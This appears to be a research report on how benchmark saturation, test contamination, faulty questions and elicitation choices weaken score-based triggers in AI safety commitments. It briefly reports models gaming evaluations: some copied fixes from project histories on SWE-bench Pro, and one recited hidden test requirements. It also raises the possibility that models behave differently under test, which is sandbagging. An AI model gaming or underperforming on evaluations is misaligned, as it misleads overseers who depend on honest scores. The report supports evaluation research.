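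Tier 4 scores rose more evenly at first. The best score on launch day was 6.25%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on a forecasting site. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported a score of 31%, against a previous best of 19%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38%.

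In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems and removed another seven, leaving 43 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). On the revised set, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75% (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). Part of the rise from 38% probably came from the repairs, since a correct solution earns no credit when the official answer is wrong.

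In September GPT-6 Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported this in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). LLM Reference, a site that collects scores, lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that Epoch AI started on 29 September.

Forecasters had not expected this so soon. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%, and thought a score of 60–70% was most likely. The correction in June makes their error look somewhat worse than it was, but a developer that relied on a similar forecast would still have planned for much more time than it got.

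Saturation also depends on whose models take the test. In October and November 2026, several new models from developers behind the leaders scored under 6% on ARC-AGI-3, including DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%, so the test was still far from saturated for those developers. This favours policies such as METR's template for trailing developers, where a benchmark can stay useful long after the leaders' models have saturated it.

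### How much warning a score gives

Log-odds allow a rough estimate of how long a benchmark stays informative. On any test, a rise from 10% to 90% takes the log-odds from −2.2 to +2.2, a gain of 4.4. If the log-odds of the leading score rise at a steady pace, two dated scores give the time $T$ that this rise takes:

$$T = 4.4 \times \frac{t_2-t_1}{L_2-L_1}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the log-odds of the scores on dates $t_1$ and $t_2$.

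On ARC-AGI-2, the leading score rose from 3.0% on 14 May 2025 to 92.5% on 9 July 2026. Its log-odds rose by 5.99 in 13.8 months, from −3.48 to +2.51. At that rate, a score takes about 10 months to rise from 10% to 90%. On ARC-AGI-3, the score rose from 0.5% in late March 2026 to 62.7% on the Standard harness in early September. Its log-odds rose by 5.81 in 5.3 months, from −5.29 to +0.52, so the same rise from 10% to 90% would take about 4 months. The first and last rows of Tier 4 up to June 2026 give about 10 months, but they mix the original problems with the corrected ones.

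Suppose a developer sets a trigger at 50% and starts preparing its safeguard when the score reaches 10%. It then has an estimated five months if scores rise as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-2, or two months if they rise as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Two months might be enough to adapt filters that the company already runs on other models, but it is far too short to build the security against state attackers that RAND considers impossible at present. A developer that reviewed its choice of tests every six months could have found ARC-AGI-3 too hard at one review and too easy at the next.

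Developers also get fewer scores than these figures suggest, because public scores come out with new models. OpenAI's published scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from 7.78% to 62.7% in eight weeks, with no result in between. Triggers at 10% and 50% would have fired on the same day. OpenAI could test more often during training, but the public would not see those results.

Two points are thin evidence for any of this. The same ARC-AGI-3 history gives very different answers depending on which pair of scores goes into the formula:

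| Pair of scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Estimated time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 0.5% in late March, 62.7% on 3 September | 4.0 months |
| 0.43% on 1 May, 62.7% on 3 September | 3.0 months |
| 7.78% on 9 July, 30.16% on 24 July | 1.3 months |
| 30.16% on 24 July, 62.7% on 3 September | 4.4 months |

The formula assumes steady progress, but progress on ARC-AGI-3 was very uneven. The early scores are also uncertain. ARC Prize changed its standard prompt around the time it tested Opus 4.8 and did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. OpenAI later reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that GPT-5.6 could do much better with different settings. If the true spring scores were higher than the published ones, models improved less by September than the published scores suggest, and the window was longer than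 4 months.

The ARC-AGI-2 estimate is more reliable. Its starting score of 3.0% falls in the range that the paper calls meaningless, but replacing it with 1.5% or 5% changes the estimate only to 9 or 11 months. The straight line between the two end points also predicts a score of about 33% in late November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and that model scored 37.6%. So a window of somewhat under a year seems fair for ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3, the evidence supports little more than a rough estimate of "a few months".

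A developer can get a little more warning out of the same benchmark by counting the problems that any model has solved on any run. When GPT-5 Pro held the Tier 4 record with 13% on a single run, models had together solved nine of the 48 problems that Epoch AI then kept private, or 19%. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19% by itself. This is only one case, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes a tenfold increase in the models' token budget in November 2025, which may have helped. The pooled count still makes sense because models often solve a problem occasionally before they solve it reliably, and someone with bad intentions can try again.

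The pooled count from repeated runs can show what current models might soon do reliably, but it is little help in predicting what the next generation will add. On the easier tiers of FrontierMath, Epoch AI found that models of the GPT-5 generation had together solved 57% of the problems, and guessed that the total would stay below 70% however many times the runs were repeated. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of those tiers.

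### Low scores reassure, high scores don't alarm

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, explains why a rule-out test loses its value. In a made-up example, testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. They give it an easier test, which a model with the ability would pass 98% of the time and a harmless model 30%. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops below 1%. If it passes, the chance rises to 45%, which justifies a closer look.

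Now suppose that harmless models improve until they pass 95% of the time. A pass then leaves the chance that a model is dangerous at about 20%, where it started, because nearly every model passes whether or not it is dangerous. Anthropic was in roughly this position with its quick biology tests.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. In the original example, if poor elicitation would make a dangerous model fail the test 30% of the time, a model that fails still has about a 10% chance of being dangerous, rather than the 1% that the testers believed. ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule causes a similar problem, since a model may understand the games and still score close to zero.

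For a rule-out test, the trigger should be near the bottom of the curve, where scores start to become less reassuring. That is probably a little above the noise, perhaps at 10% or 20% on a test like ARC-AGI-2. A trigger that low will produce many false alarms, so it should lead only to closer testing. Waiting until 90% would lose most of the warning for very little gain, because the higher score is no better evidence that the danger is real.

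People tend to read more into a high score than it shows. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC-AGI-3 as a warning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC tests, said that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. Scores rose rapidly within months. ARC Prize, the foundation that owns the test, called GPT-6 Astra a step change but did not claim that it was AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. It had also said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. If a company had promised to act on a near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score because it took such a score to mean AGI, both the company and its critics could have quoted ARC Prize in September to support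 their positions.

### What Anthropic used when its tests ran out

When Anthropic assessed whether its models could automate research, it had no working test that could rule this out. In late 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to saturating all its tests of AI research ability. Its February 2026 Risk Report still concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. That conclusion relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model.

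METR reviewed that part of the report in May 2026, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people's answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that matters more in a small sample.

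METR also objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on full automation. AI could substantially speed up AI research before it replaced the researchers, and that acceleration could contribute to the same danger without setting off a trigger that requires full automation.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone, but further evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's evaluations indicated that the model could not carry out research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report along the lines they had discussed.

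Anthropic seems to have been right about Opus 4.6, but for reasons its report did not establish. That is fairly safe when a model falls well short of the threshold, but a closer case would be harder to settle this way. The absence of public reports becomes evidence only after people have been using a model, which is too late to help decide whether to release it. METR's evaluations were more useful, though its task set was running out of hard tasks.

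METR recommended larger surveys with different framing and finer answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier signs of progress. Better surveys would help, but they would still be an awkward basis for a capability trigger. Outsiders cannot repeat them, and employees have a reason to avoid an answer they know could halt their own project.

### The case for harder tests

The natural response to a saturated test is to write a harder one. Epoch AI introduced a successor in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) on 1 September 2026, shortly before it called Tier 4 saturated. The new test consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. A model has 72 hours and $300 to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming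 language that lets a computer check proofs.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models solved none, including Claude Fable 5, which had scored 88% on Tier 4 in June. The new test thus shows a limit to the models' ability that Tier 4 no longer could. It also has practical advantages as a public trigger, because Epoch AI has published the code and problems and the checking is automatic. An outsider can therefore repeat the test without trusting a panel of mathematicians.

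The new scores, however, are at the flat bottom of the curve and may stay there for some time. A test on which four of five leading models score zero cannot rank those four or show how fast they are improving. Some of the 68 problems may be beyond any model for decades, so no one knows where the curve will level off, and a trigger set at 50% could fire next year or never.

A failure is also harder to interpret than one on Tier 4. When an OpenAI model settled one Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model might find the mathematical idea and then run out of budget translating it into Lean. Epoch AI also gave Astra extra attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved five of the problems at least once. Those attempts cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, so a well-funded user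 might get more out of the model than its score suggests.

When scores on a test get too high, developers can replace it with a harder one, but the new test may be too hard to use for safety commitments. A low score rules out a dangerous capability only if the test is easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails to solve an open problem in mathematics, for example, may still be able to attack a computer network.

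Harder tests may not stay useful longer, either. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to go beyond what ARC-AGI-2 measured, but by the rough estimate above, scores on it rose from 10% to 90% in less than half the time they took on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Until it has such a test, a commitment tied to the ARC series would have to rely on a test that the leading models have already beaten.

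## Do leaked questions and faulty tests distort the scores?

A level trigger relies on scores that reflect what a model can do. If a model saw the answers during training, a problem known as contamination, its score rises and can cause a false alarm. Faulty tests can also reject correct answers, which lowers the score and can lead to a missed alarm. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, has both problems, sometimes on the same question.

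### How test questions reach the training data

The simplest way for test questions to leak is by being copied into training data, since researchers post benchmarks online and developers collect much of their data there. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports on tests of four base models, which have been through the main stage of training but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. In an extreme case, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz.

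The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base fell only from 78.0 to 76.5, but ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6. ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them, so its real ability lies somewhere between the two figures. A threshold of 75 would also lie between them, so nobody could tell whether ERNIE had really reached it.

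Developers try to keep test questions out of their training data by searching it for matching strings of words. This misses questions with the same content in different words, which are common now that developers use models to rewrite training text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for such duplicates and found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. None of the standard filters it tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

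They also measured the effect on scores, using a reasoning test called MuSR. They split its 250 questions into halves and wrote four reworded versions of each question in one half. These 500 items replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples. They trained three small models both on this mixture and on the clean examples. On the half of MuSR that had not been reworded, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones.

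One training example in twenty was therefore a MuSR-like puzzle, which is a high proportion, and part of Olmo's gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. Still, the result suggests that publishing half of a benchmark and keeping the other half secret may not protect it, because training on reworded versions of the public half could raise scores on the secret half too.

Exact copies had a different effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, where Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained very small models from scratch on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Ten copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies scores rose sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics. The largest model had 344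 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model. The effect grew with size, so larger models may need fewer copies.

A developer can also tune a model to a test's style without using any of its questions, by training on similar tasks and on the answer format that the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checks for this by comparing scores on 89 coding tasks with scores on slightly altered versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 83.8% on the originals and 68.0% on the altered tasks. Some of that drop may be due to the altered tasks being harder.

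### How researchers detect it

Altered tasks like these are a kind of twin test, a new set of questions that needs the same skills as the original. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does much worse on the twin has probably seen the original. *VeRA* (2026) accounted for differences in difficulty by putting new numbers into both problems from the AIME mathematics competition and a control set that was similarly hard but had circulated much less. Across 16 models, accuracy fell by an average of 13.2 points more on the AIME than on the control.

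Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training. In *mmJEE-Eval* (2025), a test built from an Indian entrance exam, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 4 to 5 points lower on the 2025 exam than on those from 2019 to 2024. A gap this small could mean that the 2025 exam was harder rather than that earlier questions had leaked, although the open models in the study did no worse on it.

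The most direct evidence of a leak comes from getting a model to recite the test. A recital like ERNIE's is close to proof, but a model that cannot recite a question may still have learned from it. Some statistical methods instead use the probabilities a model gives to each word in a text to judge whether it trained on that text. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a survey in which such methods did no better than guessing.

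Another check is to withhold some questions from the developer and compare its model's scores on those questions and the rest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI kept from the public in the original version. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those 28 and 50% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. A leak should produce a higher score on the 28. The 20 unseen problems may just have been easier, but the result gives no reason to suspect OpenAI of training on the 28 it could see.

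Contamination does less harm when a trigger compares models with each other. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places. If contamination is similar across models, a rule like G42's, which compares a new model with an older one that testers have cleared, still works, whereas all the models would reach a fixed threshold early. But the 47 models date from the time of Llama 3 or earlier, and a ranking can also change if one model is much more contaminated than the others. ERNIE's average fell from first to last of four after the correction.

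### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The model succeeds if its code passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and filtered out the faulty ones.

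OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the selected problems.

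In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

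The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 81%. The company's earlier review had missed many of these faults, and so had outsiders. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "flawed", but the organization had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

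OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, so it was bound to find mostly faults that lower scores. Faults that raise scores would show up among the fixes that pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed fixes that had passed and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers sometimes reject working code for its style, so the rejected fixes were not all false passes.

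The problems had also leaked, since the projects' fixes and release notes are public. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. Those 31 problems are worth about 6 points on the benchmark, so contamination may have offset part of the points lost to faulty tests.

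OpenAI checked how far the leak went by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce fixes or descriptions from some problems in exact detail, and Gemini could do so when given only a problem's ID. OpenAI gives examples but no count.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed four models part of each problem's description but none of the code. Human experts judged that every model recalled specific details in more than 65% of the problems, and parts of the actual fix or tests in more than 18%. The researchers then disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it, without changing what the software did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. They did not fall on problems newer than the models, so the disguise had not simply made the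 work harder. If a leading model depends on familiarity to the same extent, a score of 80% is too uncertain to place it above or below a threshold of 75%.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks are longer and more realistic. Within eight months, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too in July 2026.

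OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. AI agents examined the tasks under a researcher's supervision, which led to a count of 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

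If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, yet the best one scored 80.3%. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The other faults, in about 25% of the tasks, should cause correct work to fail, which would limit scores to about 75%. To score higher, a model must have passed some of these tasks by guessing what the tests required, remembering the fix or looking it up.

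*OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, published by The Decoder, reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026) relays an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed those histories and restricted internet access. These figures are second-hand and come from a competitor of Anthropic, but the lower one is below the estimated ceiling.

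### FrontierMath

The errors in FrontierMath mostly made scores understate the models' ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, or 42% in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' ranking stayed similar but that scores rose across the board. A capable model can lose credit when a problem is misstated. Epoch AI had earlier corrected a misstated public problem that several models had answered correctly as printed.

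If the 19 faulty problems among the 50 in Tier 4 earned no credit, the highest possible score on the old version was 62%. Claude Fable 5, which scored 88% on the corrected set, would have scored about 55%. A company that had promised to act at 75% would have had no warning from the old version. The correction would then have raised the score of GPT-5.5, a model already in use, to about 75%, even though the model had not changed.

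### What faulty questions do to a 75% threshold

A short formula shows the effect of both kinds of fault:

$$S = (1-f)\,s + f\,g$$

Here $S$ is the published score, $f$ is the share of faulty questions, $s$ is the model's score on the sound questions, and $g$ is the share of faulty questions it passes. The table uses $f = 30\%$, roughly OpenAI's figure for SWE-bench Pro.

| What happens on the faulty 30% | Published score if the model solves 60% of the sound questions | If it solves 75% | If it solves 90% | Share of sound questions it must solve to reach 75% |
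|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer fails | 42% | 52.5% | 63% | Impossible |
| Every answer passes | 72% | 82.5% | 93% | 64% |
| Half always pass, half always fail | 57% | 67.5% | 78% | 86% |
| The model passes 40% from memory | 54% | 64.5% | 75% | 90% |

If 30% of a benchmark's questions are faulty and the test marks every answer to them wrong, even a perfect model scores only 70% and never reaches a trigger set at 75%. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in a popular testing program that gave the MATH benchmark's official solutions a score of about 70%, which would also have fallen short of that trigger.

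The last row combines a faulty test with a leak. Two models may both solve 90% of the sound questions, but the one that has never seen the test scores 63%, while the one that remembers some of the answers scores 75%. Only the second must have safeguards, although they are equally capable.

A drafter who knew that the faulty questions rejected every answer could lower the threshold to 52.5%. But if those questions actually accepted every answer, the trigger would fire for a model that solved only 32% of the sound questions. Choosing the right adjustment therefore requires an audit of both passes and failures, and after that audit, repairing the test is simpler than adjusting the threshold.

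Faults distort high scores the most. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests that easy questions are more likely to leak, and that much of the useful information in an old benchmark therefore comes from the hard questions that remain. But on SWE-bench Verified, most of the problems that o3 kept failing were faulty. These faults are another reason to set a threshold well below the top of the scale.

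### Who gains from a higher score

Developers currently benefit from high scores because they advertise them, and cheating is easy. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small model fine-tuned on data containing three copies of six benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on average than one fine-tuned on a similar amount of clean data. Xiao and Cheng note that later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, can conceal the contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues think the reworded duplicates they studied are probably accidental, but a developer that benefits from a leak has little reason to look for it.

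A burdensome trigger would reverse this incentive by giving developers a reason to avoid high scores. A developer close to the threshold could test with a small budget, leave known faults in the test uncorrected, or stop publishing the score. It could also clean its training data more thoroughly, which would lower the score for a good reason. Models that behave differently under test could lower it too, whatever the developer wants. This argument is based on motives rather than recorded cases, since hardly any commitment has yet attached a real burden to a public score.

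A company has an incentive to report a high score to customers and a low one to stay under a safety threshold. These incentives partly cancel if the commitment uses the score the company advertises. A company that reported 74% to avoid a threshold would have to show its customers 74% as well. This protection disappears if the company may use different set-ups for advertising and for the commitment, or if customers stop caring about the benchmark.

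A company may also abandon the benchmark. OpenAI's reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified look sound, but most benchmarks have some real faults, and a company could cite them as grounds for withdrawing if crossing a threshold would be expensive. Auditing failures tends to raise the corrected score, and auditing passes tends to lower it, so a company could also get the result it wanted by choosing which to audit, even if all its findings were correct.

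### Secret questions

After its first audit, OpenAI advised writing new questions privately, protecting published ones with passwords, and filtering training data for canary strings, which are unique markers that benchmark authors put in their files. Keeping questions secret closes off most routes for contamination, but hiding the tests only while the model is working is not enough. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tests the model cannot see as it works, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

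Testing a model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. For data security, Epoch AI avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2 by running the model through another company. This is possible only when a developer makes its model available outside its own servers.

Outsiders cannot check questions that are kept secret. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a mathematician elsewhere could not have found most of the errors that it corrected in 2026. Anyone can read the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which made the forum post's audit possible, although the auditor says the benchmark's maintainers never replied. Public access doesn't guarantee quick checking. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before OpenAI reported how many of its hardest problems were faulty.

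For a trigger with serious consequences, secret questions still seem better, because independent reviewers can check them for faults in confidence, while nobody can undo a model's training on a leaked test. The organisation that holds the questions must be independent of the developers whose models it tests. FrontierMath does not fully meet this condition, since OpenAI paid for its development and still has exclusive access to part of it.

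## How much does a score depend on who runs the model, and how?

Even a sound test with secret questions can give the same model very different scores. The tester decides how to word the questions, what software to put around the model and when to stop it, and each choice changes the result. With the underlying model held fixed, a score depends on:

- the prompt, for example whether it includes solved examples or tells the model to reason step by step
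- the tools the model can use, such as a web browser or a program that runs code
- the memory the model keeps of its earlier work on a long task
- the number of attempts, and whether the model learns that an attempt has failed
- the computing budget, usually a cap on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes
- further training, which can adapt a finished model to one kind of task at small cost

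In a safety commitment, the main worry is a score that is too low, because a badly run test can leave a dangerous model below the trigger. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers aim for the score a motivated bad actor could get out of the model with comparable effort. METR sets a similar standard for the rule-out tests in its template, and assumes the attacker has the model's full weights and code.

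Neither standard specifies when a tester should stop trying to improve a result. The Google DeepMind researchers concede that someone can always find another way to improve it. A cautious tester could put in more skilled effort than any attacker would, but the researchers think that time would probably be better spent on other safety work. They leave open how much effort is appropriate.

### Two scores on one day

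On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published twelve results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had run the model in two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
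|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, this harness replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction.

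The harness affected Astra's score much more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. A trigger set at 75% would have fired at all six effort levels in the Provider Adapter harness and at none in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already traced the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester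 scored 48%.

OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its own products, ChatGPT and Codex, use them. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it does not use provider-specific settings for its official scores, to keep comparisons fair. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface. It decided to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled, starting with Astra.

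A comparison between companies, such as G42's rule for clearing new models, needs a common interface. A trigger meant to catch what users can do with a model should use the set-up that users get, which for Astra is closer to the Provider Adapter. The foundation also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a route-finder and separate programs for combat and for moving guards. ARC Prize warns that such results reflect the model and its tools together, and that its human players had no such help. That is a good reason to leave the results out of a comparison with people, but they are still relevant to misuse, because a malicious user would have the tools as well as the model.

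### Improvements that come after the test

People keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its developer has tested it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much such improvements were worth in the early years of chatbots. Because the improvements had been tested on different benchmarks, they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain:

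$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used to train the model, and $C'$ is what a model without the improvement would need for the same score. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computing power to train. The gain was therefore more than 20, although the extra training used about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training.

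Most of the improvements in the survey helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. On many benchmarks, telling a model to think step by step helped more than a ninefold increase would have. On a mathematics test, having a second model pick the best of 100 candidate answers helped more than a 26-fold increase would have, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive. Where an improvement needed further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

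These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers without running their own experiments, and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps mainly with arithmetic. Some of the methods have since become standard, so a well-run test in 2026 already includes them. The gains that matter for a trigger are the further ones people will find after the test.

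Outsiders were still finding ways to get better results from existing models in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's ARC competition, calls the refinement loop the defining theme of the year. In such a loop, a program repeatedly improves its solution to a task using feedback on each try. Some of these loops ran on top of commercial AI systems, so their builders could improve a model's results without retraining it.

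Developers' policies say little about how they allow for the effect of who runs a model, and how. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 25% for its treatment of later improvements. It praised the developer for considering that automated AI research might produce unexpected improvements, but called for an explanation of how the tests accounted for them. It also noted that users of reasoning models can often get better results by paying for more computing.

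### What a bigger computing budget buys

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured the effect of that extra computing in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much higher token limits than usual on private hacking tasks, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models couldn't solve them.

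Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If $S(B)$ is the success rate with a budget of $B$ tokens, then

$$S(B) = S(B_0) + k\,\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

where $B_0$ is a smaller budget and $k$ is the number of points that each doubling adds. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so $k$ is about 5.4 points. If a trigger is set at 20%, this model stays below it with a budget of 10 million tokens and crosses it at about 14 million. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since no success rate exceeds 100%.

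The larger token budgets are affordable. A run with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, tested models on simulated attacks against whole networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special technical skill from the operator. A test that stops at 2 million tokens therefore measures only what an attacker could do while spending very little.

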